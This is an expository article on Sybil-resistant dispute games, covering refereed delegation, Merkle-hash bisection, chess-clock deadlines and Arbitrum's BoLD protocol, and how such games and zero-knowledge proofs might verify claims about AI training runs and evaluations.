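# Sybil-resistant dispute games for verifying AI training and evaluation claims

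## Checking a computation too long for the checker to repeat

A dispute game is a procedure for settling disagreements about the result of a long computation. Several parties submit claims to a referee, who can carry out only a tiny part of the computation. The referee narrows each disagreement down to one small step, runs that step, and rejects any claim that is wrong about it. Cryptographers devised the method for outsourcing computation to strangers, blockchain engineers built working systems on it, and more recently researchers have adapted it to neural networks. A dispute game is Sybil-resistant if it still finds the true result, at an acceptable cost and without too much delay, when one attacker enters under any number of false identities.

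Suppose a sponsor specifies a training run completely, including the initial weights, the training data and their order, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) and every other setting. Five parties say they have carried it out. Three report the same final weights, and the other two each report something different. At most one of the three answers is right, and a referee, such as a regulator, a customer or a program on a blockchain, has to decide which.

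A referee who could repeat the run would have little need for the five parties, but large runs are too expensive to repeat. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites estimates of 60 to 120 million dollars for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs.

### Why the referee cannot count votes

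On an open network, a checker can't safely accept the answer that most parties report. Majority voting works if most participants are honest and each reports once, but nothing on an open network enforces the second condition. A participant there is only a name that persists from one message to the next, usually a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate a thousand keys in moments. Matching reports may therefore all come from one attacker, who would add more names if honest parties joined to outvote them.

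*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed this problem and proved that the usual defences achieve little. If the referee requires every identity to prove that it has real resources, for instance by solving a computational puzzle within a time limit, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can still maintain ρ identities. If the entry test requires eight GPUs, an attacker with 10,000 GPUs gets 1,250 votes. The referee must also test all identities at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same machines to pass under any number of names. Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem either, because if q vouchers are enough, an attacker with q accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes.

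Douceur concluded that only a central authority that certifies identities can stop a Sybil attack, unless we make unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and perfect coordination. Such an authority can be easy to overlook. For example, a system that counts internet addresses relies on the body that allocates them. A company register is also such an authority, but an imperfect one here because two registered firms may have the same owner.

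In refereed delegation, a client gives the same task to several untrusted parties, and a weak referee resolves any disagreement by testing their claims instead of counting votes. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to machine learning and notes that a majority vote needs most of the providers to be honest, while refereed delegation needs only one. A false claim about a deterministic computation contains at least one wrong step, and that step is wrong however many parties support the claim. Refereed delegation can therefore still succeed with one honest party among 1,001, where a majority vote would fail.

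The weaker assumption has limits. If every party is dishonest, the referee in *Verde* still eliminates all claims but one and accepts the remaining claim, which is false. An honest party also needs money, computing power and a way to get its messages to the referee. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) therefore defines "one honest player" as a quantity of resources, not as a person. An attacker who cannot outvote the honest side may still try to exhaust those resources (a resource exhaustion attack) or repeatedly postpone the verdict (a delay attack). Dispute games differ mostly in how well they withstand these two attacks.

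### Fingerprints of a long computation

To test a claim in pieces, the referee needs the computation in a form that comes apart. The parties agree on an initial state S₀ and on a deterministic step function, so that

Sₜ = step(Sₜ₋₁).

In a training run, the state consists of the model's weights and the optimizer's internal records. Each step processes one batch of data and updates both. A saved state is called a checkpoint. Two honest parties must reach states identical to the last bit, a property called bitwise reproducibility. Ordinary GPU software does not guarantee this, because different chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c).

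For a model with 8 billion parameters at 32 bits each, the state takes 96 gigabytes, with 32 for the weights and 64 for the records of Adam, a common optimizer. The parties therefore exchange state hashes instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string (32 bytes in the case of SHA-256), and a good one is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. If two parties send the same state hash, the referee can treat their states as identical without seeing either.

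A Merkle tree extends this from one state to a whole history. Consider a run of only four steps, with state hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and let H be the hash function. The party hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

a = H(h₁, h₂)  
b = H(h₃, h₄)  
r = H(a, b)

The root r commits the party to all four leaves in their order. To show later that h₃ was the third leaf, the party sends h₃ with a membership proof, which consists of h₄ and a. The referee computes H(h₃, h₄), hashes a with the result, and checks that the outcome equals r. Passing the check with a different third leaf would require a collision in the hash function. The proof grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves, from two hashes for four leaves to 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for about a million.

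When the leaves are the successive state hashes of a computation, the root is its computation hash. Suppose a rival agrees with the first party up to step 2 and then departs from it, so that its leaves are h₁, h₂, h₃* and h₄*. The two roots differ. The referee asks both parties for the two hashes just below the root and sees that the left ones match and the right ones do not. It then asks for the leaves on the right and finds that h₃ and h₃* differ. Both parties accept h₂, so the referee has only to carry out step 3 from there. This repeated halving is bisection, and for a million steps it takes about 20 rounds. (One step of a large training run is still a heavy job, and Verde goes on to narrow the dispute to a single operator, such as one matrix multiplication.)

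Hashing makes lies easy to locate but does not discourage them, so most dispute games also require a bond, a sum of money that a party deposits with a claim and loses if the claim is defeated. An attacker can still create identities for free but must risk a bond on every false claim. Larger bonds are a stronger deterrent, but honest parties have to post them too, and Nehab and colleagues object that expensive bonds shut out the small independent participants whose presence makes the one-honest-party assumption believable.

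The main protocols come from work on optimistic rollups. A rollup carries out transactions outside a blockchain such as Ethereum, because computing is cheaper there, and reports only the resulting state to the blockchain. An optimistic rollup treats that report as correct unless somebody disputes it within a challenge period, which is about a week on Ethereum. The blockchain acts as the referee and has very little computing power to spare. Anybody may take part, so the designers could not assume that identities were scarce.

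### What a cryptographic proof offers, and what it costs

A more direct solution is for the party that ran the computation to also produce a cryptographic proof of correct execution, which the referee can check with little effort. The referee then needs no second party, bonds or challenge period. Sybils gain no advantage, because having more identities doesn't make a proof easier to forge. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also keeps the weights secret. Nehab and colleagues, whose own work is on dispute games, say that such proofs are in theory the better choice for rollups.

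Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a program's execution takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For inference, the use of a finished model, the overhead has since fallen to roughly 100 times. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the processing of 4,096 tokens by a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. The proof took 50 times as long as the same work takes in the matching inference engine, and about 90 times as long as in ordinary 8-bit serving software. FlashProve, which Anthropic described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times the time needed to process the same prompt in a standard deployment.

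These figures are for an integer version of the model, which both systems use because proofs work on exact arithmetic. The proof describes what users receive only if the provider serves that version. On a standard text collection, the most likely next token in Solberg's integer version matched the original 16-bit model's at 86.3 percent of positions. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret set of weights.

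Training remains much harder to prove. Each step includes a backward pass and a weight update as well as the forward pass, and there may be millions of steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly 1,000 times the cost of the step itself. Low-rank fine-tuning is the easy case because it changes only a small add-on and leaves the base model fixed. For full training, a common reference point is 15 minutes per step, which *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces to VGG-11, an image classifier far smaller than any current language model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a proof would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training. Proving a 100-million-dollar run would cost 100 billion dollars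 at a factor of 1,000 and 50 trillion at a factor of 500,000.

Two proposals avoid proving the whole training run. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. The proof shows how well the model performs but not how it was trained. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving randomly chosen pieces of a run, and estimate that the preparations would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Their estimate excludes the cost of the proofs themselves. Nobody has built their design, and they list thirteen open problems with it.

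A dispute game takes less computation than a proof because it needs only hashes until somebody disagrees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a time of 5.8 milliseconds for committing to the entire trace of an inference with a Merkle tree, against 388 seconds for a full proof of an inference by Llama-2-7B. Hashing adds less to the total than the second party does, since that party has to run the whole computation to have something to compare. Arun and colleagues estimate the total at less than ten times the original computation. A proof that takes 90 times the original computation may already be the simpler choice for a short evaluation, particularly where no trustworthy second party has access to the weights, but it is not yet an option for a long training run.

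### Three things a developer may want to show

Proofs and dispute games both concern statements of the form "this program on this input gives this output". A developer may also want outsiders to believe that a model took only a certain amount of compute, or that the developer ran nothing else. Evidence for one of these statements does not necessarily establish the others.

Compute matters because laws refer to it. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations of cumulative training compute for models with systemic risk, and relies on developers to report their own totals. Once a dispute game has confirmed the result of a specified run, anyone can count the operations in the specification. But that count leaves out failed attempts and any earlier training that went into the initial weights. A correct result also does not show which machines did the work. Song states this explicitly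 for proofs of inference, which establish that the provider holds a valid record of the computation but not which GPU carried it out.

An agreement to slow down AI development would most need the statement "We ran nothing else." *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page on the research organisation FAR.AI's site, anticipates strong demand from developers and governments for credible evidence that they have limited high-risk development, and Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with such limits. These proofs could only be part of the answer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a trainer who produces all the commitments could fabricate a consistent set for a computation that never took place. Their design therefore has an auditor install devices that record the traffic between machines. Those devices miss traffic inside a machine and cannot record anything in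 a data centre that the auditor does not know about.

A dispute game starts when somebody posts a different result for the same program and input, so nobody can dispute a run they don't know about, including an evaluation run. A game can settle whether a particular model scores 71 percent on particular questions with a fixed random seed, but not whether the developer ran the evaluation twenty times with different seeds and reported the best result.

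## The two-party bisection game and how free identities defeat it

Dispute games grew out of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems need. In a refereed game, two powerful parties argue before a weak referee. One tries to convince the referee that the answer to a question is yes, the other that it is no, and the referee trusts neither of them. Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 how much a referee can learn this way. As *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) recounts, they completed the proof that a referee limited to polynomial time can settle exactly the questions that a computer could answer in exponential time. (Polynomial time grows as a fixed power of the length of the question, exponential time far faster.)

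With only one untrusted party, the referee can settle only the questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, which most theorists think is a smaller set. Feige and Kilian found the same limit for two opposed parties when the game has just two turns. The extra power therefore depends on both an opponent and a longer exchange.

These results assume parties with unlimited computing power. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum turned the idea into a protocol for a weak client who hires several cloud servers. The client gets the correct result as long as one server is honest, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. They built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on live clouds. Their journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*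 (2013), named the method and added a one-round protocol for computations that split well into parallel parts.

The only cryptography the multi-round protocol needs is a collision-resistant hash function. Hashing also removed the need for private channels between the referee and the parties. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, note that the earliest protocol required these channels, which a blockchain could not have offered because everyone can read the messages it receives.

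### Eight steps with an error at the sixth

Suppose two parties run the same eight-step computation from an agreed starting state, and one of them, the rival, makes an error at step 6. In Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's game, a claim is just the hash of the final state, so the referee starts with two different hashes for state 8. The referee then narrows the dispute by repeatedly asking both parties for the state hash at the midpoint of the range still in dispute.

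| Steps in doubt | Midpoint | Do the two hashes match? | Steps still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | state 4 | yes | 5 to 8 |
| 5 to 8 | state 6 | no | 5 and 6 |
| 5 and 6 | state 5 | yes | 6 |

After three halvings the referee has one hash for state 5, which both parties accept, and two different hashes for state 6. It now has to run step 6 itself, but it does not have state 5, which may take up gigabytes.

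Nehab and Teixeira describe how a party can supply only the part of the state that the step touches. The state hash is the root of a Merkle tree built over the words in the machine's memory. Suppose step 6 adds two numbers and stores the sum. The party sends a log of every read and write, giving the address, the value stored there, and the neighbouring hashes that connect the value to the root. For a read, the referee checks that the value belongs to state 5. For a write, it checks the old value in the same way, then recomputes the root from the new value and the same neighbouring hashes. After the last entry, the referee has the correct hash of state 6. The party wins if this matches the hash it claimed, and loses otherwise. For a memory of about a billion words, each log entry needs 30 neighbouring hashes, or 960 bytes.

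The rival may also lie during the game, for instance by giving a false hash for state 4 although its own run was correct up to that point. This only changes where the referee catches it. The disputed stretch always starts at a state the honest party accepts, which is therefore correct, and ends at a state for which the rival gave a false hash. The dispute moves to the second half if the rival gives the correct hash for the midpoint, and to the first half if it gives a false one. Either way, the remaining stretch still has a correct start and a false end. This also holds when only one step is left, so the referee can expose the error by running that step. An honest party that keeps answering therefore wins every time, barring a collision in the hash function.

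The referee computes only a few hashes per halving, and a trillion steps take only 40 halvings, twice as many as a million, so the length of the computation hardly affects its work. The parties do more work because they must produce states from the middle of the run. An honest party that keeps a copy of the state at the start of the disputed stretch has to recompute half of the run, then at most a quarter, then an eighth, which adds up to no more than one extra run. It must also hash the whole state at every halving, which for the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier means hashing 96 gigabytes about 20 times.

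A party can reduce the number of rounds by reporting more hashes in each one. If it reports hashes of 31 evenly spaced states instead of a single midpoint, each round shrinks the disputed stretch by a factor of 32, and a dispute over a million steps takes four rounds.

### Arbitrum's first protocol and the chess clock

*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder et al., 2018) adapted the game for blockchains. The claimant and the challenger each post a bond. The claimant then names the midpoint state, which splits the claim into two smaller claims, and the challenger chooses which one to dispute. An honest claimant can defend either one, and an honest challenger can always find a false one, because the original claim would be true if both smaller claims were.

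When a single step remains, the claimant has to prove it. Kalodner and colleagues designed a virtual machine (a simulated computer) specifically for this proof. It stores data in nested groups of at most eight values instead of ordinary flat memory, which keeps the proof of any one instruction below a small fixed size. The winner gets its bond back plus half of the loser's, and the other half pays the blockchain for refereeing.

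A party that expects to lose may stop answering, so the game also needs deadlines. Kalodner and colleagues gave each move its own time limit, and a party that missed one lost the game. This works badly if an attacker can keep honest messages off the blockchain. The usual assumption for Ethereum is that an attacker can censor messages for about a week in total, either all at once or in pieces. Since the attacker could use the whole week on any one move, every deadline would have to be longer than a week. A dishonest party could then take a week over each of its 20 moves, and a single game would last 20 weeks.

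The version of Arbitrum that went live in 2020 uses chess clocks instead, as described in *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the company behind Arbitrum. Each party has one clock for the entire game, which runs only while that party has to move. A party whose clock reaches zero loses. Each clock starts with one challenge period, which is the censorship budget plus the few hours an honest party needs to make all its moves. The attacker can block honest messages for a week in total, not a week for each move. The two clocks together hold two challenge periods, so a game between two parties ends within about two weeks.

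### Losing on purpose

These protections cover only a party that plays its own game, so a true claim can still lose if somebody else defends it badly.

In the eight-step game, an attacker can create a Sybil that reports the true state 8. When this Sybil plays against the party defending the false claim, it gives a wrong hash for state 4 and loses. If the referee then threw out the true final state along with the Sybil, the attacker would have eliminated the true claim. The referee must therefore count a defeat only against the party that played. Honest parties also cannot rely on one another, because no one can tell an honest supporter of the true claim from a Sybil that plans to lose on purpose, so each honest party has to post its own bond and play its own games.

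Kalodner and colleagues identified a version of this trick in 2018. If a claim became final once its author had beaten a challenger, an attacker could post a false claim, challenge it under a second name and lose deliberately. In their protocol, a challenged claim therefore never takes effect, even if its author wins, although the author may post it again. But this rule lets a malicious party stall progress indefinitely by challenging every claim. Each challenge costs that party at least half a bond, and they assumed that whoever set up a program would choose a bond large enough to deter this. They also limited the danger by restricting participation to a fixed list of managers named when the program was created.

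Without such a list, the number of parties is unlimited, and both of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's methods for handling more than two parties work poorly. In each round of the sequential method, all remaining parties play together. The referee finds the earliest step on which any of them disagree, runs that step, and eliminates those who were wrong about it. Each round removes at least one dishonest party, but an attacker can place each Sybil's first error at a different step, so that only one leaves at a time. If a round takes a week, 1,000 Sybils can delay the verdict for 19 years.

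The parallel method avoids the wait by starting a separate game for every pair of parties that disagree. With M honest and N corrupt parties, the honest ones play M × N games. Ten honest parties facing 1,000 Sybils would play 10,000 games, each playing 1,000 at once. Alvarez and colleagues point out that the forfeited bonds may not cover the honest parties' fees, because each bond has to pay for M games. In this example, each game gets a tenth of a bond. Requiring another bond for every game would solve that problem, but the honest parties would then need far more money before they could start, which helps an attacker who wants to exhaust them.

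Nehab and Teixeira explain why a knockout tournament fails with ordinary claims, even though an honest party would need to win only ten matches to outlast 1,000 opponents. The bracket eventually pairs two parties who report the same final state, and the referee has no grounds for eliminating either. Merging them into a team doesn't help, because a Sybil on the honest party's team can give false answers about the intermediate states, and the referee must then settle disputes inside the team as well. In the worst case, colluding Sybils can force the referee to check every step of the computation, which the game is meant to avoid.

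### A hundred weeks for fifty bonds

Arbitrum's live protocol compromised between the two methods by letting many games run at once but limiting each party to one at a time. According to the Arbitrum forum post *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*, two parties backing rival claims could start a game whenever neither was already in one, and the loser forfeited its bond and left the dispute. This reduced the number of games the honest side had to play from M × N to N.

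It also created a queue. Alvarez and colleagues describe how an attacker with N identities can exploit it, and the attack is easiest to follow with N = 50 and a challenge period of one week. One Sybil posts a false claim. The other 49 put their bonds on the true claim, where they look like any other honest supporter. The attacker then arranges for the false claimant to meet all of its accomplices before it meets anyone honest. (Alvarez and colleagues assume, conservatively, that an attacker can control the order in which the blockchain processes messages.)

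In each of these sham games, both players let their clocks run down before the accomplice loses, so each game takes two weeks and all 49 take 98 weeks. An honest party then plays the false claimant, who can make this last game take up to two more weeks before losing. The attacker has delayed the verdict by about 100 weeks for 50 bonds, or in general by about 2N challenge periods for N bonds. More honest parties would not have shortened the delay, because they would have waited in the same queue.

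The attacker's actual cost may be even lower. Nehab and Teixeira describe a payout rule that gives the winner of a game half of the loser's bond. In a sham game the winner is the attacker's own Sybil, so under that rule the attacker would recover almost half of the bond it forfeited.

Larger bonds make the attack more expensive but shut out small participants. With no bond, anyone could delay the result forever, as a reply in the forum thread *Delay Attacks on Rollups* points out. Nehab and Teixeira add that the right size depends on what is at stake. If the bond is fixed, some disputes will be valuable enough for an attacker to keep paying for delay. If it rises with the value in dispute, only wealthy parties can contest the biggest claims, which most need checking. A verdict on an AI model that takes 100 weeks may come after people have stopped using the model.

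Arbitrum dealt with the attack by allowing only parties on an approved list to take part. The list held a little more than ten parties, all with established reputations. This brought back the central authority that Douceur had thought unavoidable. Cartesi, another rollup project, had built its first system on the same game, and its documentation page *Permissionless Refereed Tournament* describes the same weakness.

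### Claims that nobody can misplay

Nehab and Teixeira proposed a repair in December 2022. Each party commits to its whole run, not only its final state, by posting a computation hash and a proof that the run begins from the agreed state. The referee can then check every answer a party gives during bisection.

Bisection now goes down the two Merkle trees from their roots, as in the four-step example earlier. At each level the referee asks for the next pair of hashes and checks that they hash to the one above. In the eight-step game, three requests lead it to step 6, which it runs from state 5, as before.

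The game is as short as the old one, but a Sybil that has posted the true computation hash can no longer lose by giving wrong answers, because only one pair of hashes fits the root at each point, barring a collision. The Sybil can still refuse to answer, but the referee accepts an answer from anyone who backs the claim, so an honest party can answer instead. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a forum post by a Cartesi contributor, notes that inaction is the only way left to lose with the true claim, which would require every honest party to stay silent until the time ran out.

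Games are now between claims, and it no longer matters who makes the moves. Nehab and colleagues write that computation hashes "reveal lies instead of just liars". Their later protocol does not need the players' signatures. Strangers can defend the same claim without trusting one another or making arrangements, because the referee rejects every false move made for that claim.

This removes the basis of the delay attack. The 49 accomplices who backed the true claim would now add to the honest side, and the false claimant could not use them to fill a queue. The honest side also needs only one bond instead of M. Alvarez and colleagues, who arrived at the same idea independently and made it public in August 2023, work out its effect on the fully parallel method. The honest side plays one game against each false claim, so the number of games falls from M × N to N, and the dispute ends within two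 challenge periods however many Sybils take part.

An attacker can still post many different false claims, with a bond for each. Identical claims merge, whether true or false, so an extra Sybil helps the attacker only if it posts a new false claim. The honest side has to outlast these claims. Of the two main protocols, BoLD has the honest side answer every false claim at the same time, while Cartesi's tournaments let false claims eliminate one another.

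### Why nobody hashes every step

A full computation hash needs a state hash for every step. On a rollup, a step is one instruction of a simulated processor. Changing one word in a memory of a billion words means recomputing the 30 hashes on the path to the root of the memory's hash tree, and each of these takes a real processor hundreds of instructions. Hashing would then take thousands of times as long as the computation. The hashes also need storage. Nehab and Teixeira tested their protocol on a program of 10,248,000,888 instructions, for which the state hashes alone would fill about 328 gigabytes.

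They therefore use a sparse computation hash, which records the state only at intervals. In their test the interval was 2²⁴ steps, or about 17 million, so the whole program needed only about 611 state hashes. Bisection over a sparse hash can find the interval that contains the first disagreement but not the exact step. The parties then post new computation hashes for that interval alone, with a state hash every 2¹⁴ steps, and play again. A third level records every 128th step and a fourth records every step. Tracing one disagreement to a single step takes fewer than 2,000 state hashes instead of 10 billion.

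The test program calculated electricity bills for 100 households, running under Linux inside Cartesi's simulated machine with standard tools such as Python and a database. Nehab and Teixeira set one honest party against 300 dishonest ones, and the honest party won. Some of the dishonest parties altered a household's meter readings before or after the program checked their signature, while others changed the finished bill. Computing the first sparse hash raised the program's running time from 109 to 250 seconds on one processor core, or to 163 seconds with eight cores doing the hashing. The whole dispute took 128 minutes, with every party running on the same 48-core machine. This is good evidence that the computing load is manageable, but it tells us little about delay on a real blockchain, because nobody in the test blocked messages and no party had a week on its clock.

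Rollups may need to cover much longer computations. Alvarez and colleagues give the example of 2⁵⁵ steps, about 36 quadrillion. With one state hash every 2²⁵ steps, the first level needs 2³⁰ hashes, or about a billion, and the second level needs 2²⁵, or about 34 million. In their experience, three levels reduce the work to a reasonable amount.

However, sparse hashes bring back part of the old problem, because they fix the states at the ends of each interval but not the states in between. Two parties may post the same sparse hash and still disagree when the game moves into an interval, either because one of them is lying or because a Sybil joined the true claim to cause trouble at the next level. The referee therefore has to treat each level as a new dispute with new claims. Each new claim needs its own bond, since otherwise an attacker could create Sybils cheaply at the lower levels, and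 the honest side must post these bonds too. Each level also needs its own time allowance for blocked messages, so in a simple design, three levels would take three times as long as one.

A larger final step would make the extra levels unnecessary. Nehab and colleagues propose that the last step of the game should cover many instructions, and that the party defending it should give the referee a cryptographic proof of that step instead of a log to replay. The computation hash then needs only one state hash for each larger step, and it leaves no gaps in which allies could disagree. Producing a proof still takes far more computation than the step it covers, but a party has to prove only the one step that bisection identifies.

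## BoLD, in which the honest side answers every false claim at once

Arbitrum built BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) to replace its earlier dispute game, which it had restricted to approved parties because of the 100-week delay attack. Users who withdraw money from a rollup have to wait until any dispute ends, and BoLD limits that wait. Each claim is a hash of the computation, so all honest parties defend the same claim and answer every false one at once. Extra Sybils therefore don't lengthen the dispute, but every false claim adds to the honest side's costs.

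### What the attacker can do

Alvarez and colleagues treat all honest parties as one player and all dishonest parties as another, the attacker. Time passes in rounds, and on Ethereum a round is one block, or 12 seconds. In each round the honest side sends its moves. The attacker reads them, then decides which moves the referee will process and in what order, and it can put its own first.

An honest move normally gets through within δ rounds. The attacker can also censor up to C rounds in total, and each censored round delays every waiting honest move by one round. C, the censorship budget, is about a week. In the model, the referee always applies the rules correctly and can process any number of moves in a round.

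### A graph of claims

The referee keeps a graph in which each node is a claim about one stretch of the computation. A node contains a hash of the history before the stretch and a hash of the states within it. A root node covers the whole computation. Two nodes are rivals if they cover the same stretch and have the same history hash but different state hashes.

Anyone can post a new root with a bond. When a node has a rival, anyone can split the node into two halves by supplying two hashes that combine into the node's hash. Once a node covers a single step, anyone can send the referee a proof of that step.

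After both rivals have been split, exactly one pair of their halves will be rivals. If the two sides agree on the first half, they produce the same node for it, and their second halves are rivals. If they disagree on the first half, their first halves are rivals, but their second halves are not, because those start from different histories. The dispute therefore narrows as it does in the two-party game, but nobody has an assigned opponent. The honest side needs to split each of its nodes only once, however many rivals that node has.

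### Clocks that run while nobody objects

Every node has a clock that starts when the node enters the graph and stops permanently when a rival appears. A node that already has a rival when it enters never accumulates any time. Time without a rival counts as evidence for a claim because an honest party would have objected to a false one.

A node's total is the time on its own clock plus the smaller of the totals of its two halves, because a claim is true only if both halves are true. A proved step counts as infinite time. The first root whose total reaches a threshold T wins.

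Take the eight-step computation again, with a false claim that goes wrong at step 6, and let T be seven days. (The example ignores the minutes that ordinary moves take.)

| Day | What happens | Total of the true claim | Total of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The honest side posts the true claim | 0 days | none |
| 2 | The attacker posts the false claim; the honest side splits the true one | 2 days | 0 days |
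| 5 | The attacker splits the false claim; the honest side splits its own version of steps 5 to 8 | 5 days | 0 days |
| 7 | The attacker has made no further move | 7 days, and wins | 0 days |

The attacker did nothing for three days after day 2, and the true claim gained all three days. The false claim gains time only while one of its disputed parts has no rival, which happens only if the honest side is late. If the attacker had split steps 5 to 8 further on day 5 and blocked the honest reply for four days, the false claim would have gained those four days. The honest side would have caught up with its moves on day 9 and won on day 11.

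### Why the dispute ends within two challenge periods

Let k be the number of halvings from the whole computation to a single step. Alvarez and colleagues prove that the true claim always wins if

T > C + (δ + 1)(k + 2),

and that it does so by round

T + C + (δ + 1)(k + 2).

The second expression is less than 2T, or two challenge periods. For example, with 26 halvings and a normal delay of up to 50 blocks, the last term is 1,428 blocks, or a little under five hours, so the threshold is about a week and five hours.

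The proof follows any path down the graph from the true root. In each round, the path gains a round of clock time unless an honest move is pending. In that case, the move arrives and lengthens the path, or it is still within its normal delay, or the attacker spends one round of its censorship budget C. A path can grow only k + 2 times, and each move has a normal delay of at most δ rounds, so these cases take up at most C + (δ + 1)(k + 2) rounds. The path gains time in all the others. By the final round, every path from the true root has gained at least T rounds of clock time.

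Every false root has a path that rivals one of these true paths at each level. Only one of the two paths can gain time in any round. Since the true path has taken at least T rounds, the false path can have gained at most C + (δ + 1)(k + 2) rounds, which is less than T.

Neither formula depends on the number of false claims, because the honest side replies to all of them in parallel. A censored round delays all those replies together, so the attacker uses up its censorship budget just as fast with a thousand disputes as with one. If the attacker never censors, the dispute takes about one challenge period.

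Updating thousands of clocks every 12 seconds is impractical on a blockchain, so it records only when each node appeared and when it first had a rival. Once the true claim has accumulated enough time, the honest side asks the referee to add up the totals from the bottom of the graph to the top. This adds a few hours to the limit.

A week of censorship is a cautious assumption. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), a week contains about 50,000 Ethereum blocks, and the honest side needs to get at most about 60 transactions into them. About 2 percent of block builders choose transactions with the default software, which would account for about 1,000 blocks in a week. To keep an honest move out of one of those blocks, an attacker would have to fill nearly the whole block with transactions that pay higher fees.

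### What the honest side pays

Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Alvarez and colleagues show that each false root can draw the honest side down at most one full path, with k splits, one proof and k + 1 requests to update totals. For N false claims, the honest side's gas is therefore at most

N × (k × split + proof + (k + 1) × update),

where each word stands for the gas that one such move uses. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, puts numbers on this. Victor Shoup is one of BoLD's designers, and his note covers a version with a single level and a cryptographic proof of the last step. A split takes about 500,000 gas and checking the proof takes 300,000. With 26 splits, one path costs 13.3 million gas, or about 1.3 ETH at a fairly high gas price. (ETH is Ethereum's currency, worth about 2,000 dollars when he wrote in April 2025. He leaves out the updates.)

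The resource ratio is the attacker's spending on bonds and gas divided by what the honest side must spend in reply. It excludes the honest side's first bond, which somebody must post even without an attack. If the bond is S and one path costs P, N false claims cost the attacker at least N × S and the honest side at most N × P, so the ratio is at least S/P. A bond of 13 ETH gives a ratio of 10, and one of 130 ETH gives 100.

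The honest side has to post the same bond, however, so a very large one also makes defence expensive. Suppose the attacker has a total budget A and spends all of it on bonds. It can make A/S false claims, and the honest side needs at most

(A/S) × P + S.

This sum is smallest when S is the square root of A × P, and it then equals twice that square root. Shoup applies this to an attacker with 3 million ETH. The best bond is then about 2,000 ETH, and the honest side needs about 4,000 ETH in all, so the attacker must spend about 750 times as much as the honest side. If the attacker had four times the money, the honest side would need only twice as much.

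### Several levels, and bonds that multiply

Arbitrum One, the project's main rollup, cannot use such a favourable arrangement because its disputes can cover up to 2⁶⁹ steps. BoLD therefore uses sparse hashes at three levels: whole blocks of transactions, large groups of instructions, and single instructions. Participants must post new bonds for the finer claims at each lower level.

Because a Sybil can post a false finer claim beneath the same true node, the referee counts the largest total among the finer claims, so one well-defended finer claim is enough to support the node above it. The clocks carry over from level to level, and the attacker has only one censorship budget for the whole dispute, so a dispute with three levels still finishes within two challenge periods.

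The Sybil's false finer claim can even help the true root win by gaining time for it. Alvarez and colleagues call such claims "frenemies". These claims do not endanger the verdict, but they complicate refunds because the blockchain's record does not show which finer claim was honest. In the first implementation, somebody who knows the computation's starting state has to work out the refunds outside the blockchain.

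The bonds are the more serious cost. An attacker who posts N false claims at one level can force the honest side to post N bonds at the level below, without posting any there itself. To keep a ratio of ρ, each bond must therefore be about ρ times the bond one level down. With three levels, a ratio of 10 and a basic gas cost of γ, the bonds are roughly 10γ, 100γ and 1,000γ from bottom to top. With a ratio of 1, they only need to rise by equal amounts, to γ, 2γ and 3γ, but an attacker with slightly more money can exhaust the honest side's funds.

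Alvarez and colleagues propose replacing fixed bonds with bonds that rise with each rival claim, so that the first claim at a given point costs S, the second 2S, the third 3S and so on. Even if 100 false claims arrive before the true one, the attacker pays 5,050 times S in bonds and the honest side pays 101 times S. The honest side's advantage grows with the size of the attack, and nobody has to guess the attacker's budget beforehand. Shoup adds that the bond stays small while nobody is attacking. By his formulas, defence costs about 40 percent more than with the best fixed bond.

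This scheme also weakens as levels are added. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of false claims N with one level, but only to the square root of N with two and the fourth root with three. With three levels, going from one false claim to 10,000 therefore improves the ratio by a factor of about 10. Alvarez and colleagues consider the scheme practical for one or two levels but prefer multiplying bonds for three or more. Arbitrum One uses multiplying bonds.

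### The bonds on Arbitrum One

BoLD went live on Arbitrum One on 12 February 2025 and opened its disputes to anyone who can post a bond. Arbitrum lists bonds of 3,600 ETH for a top-level claim, 555 ETH for a middle-level claim and 79 ETH for a lowest-level claim. The two higher bonds are each 6.5 to 7 times the one below, as the rule for multiplying bonds requires.

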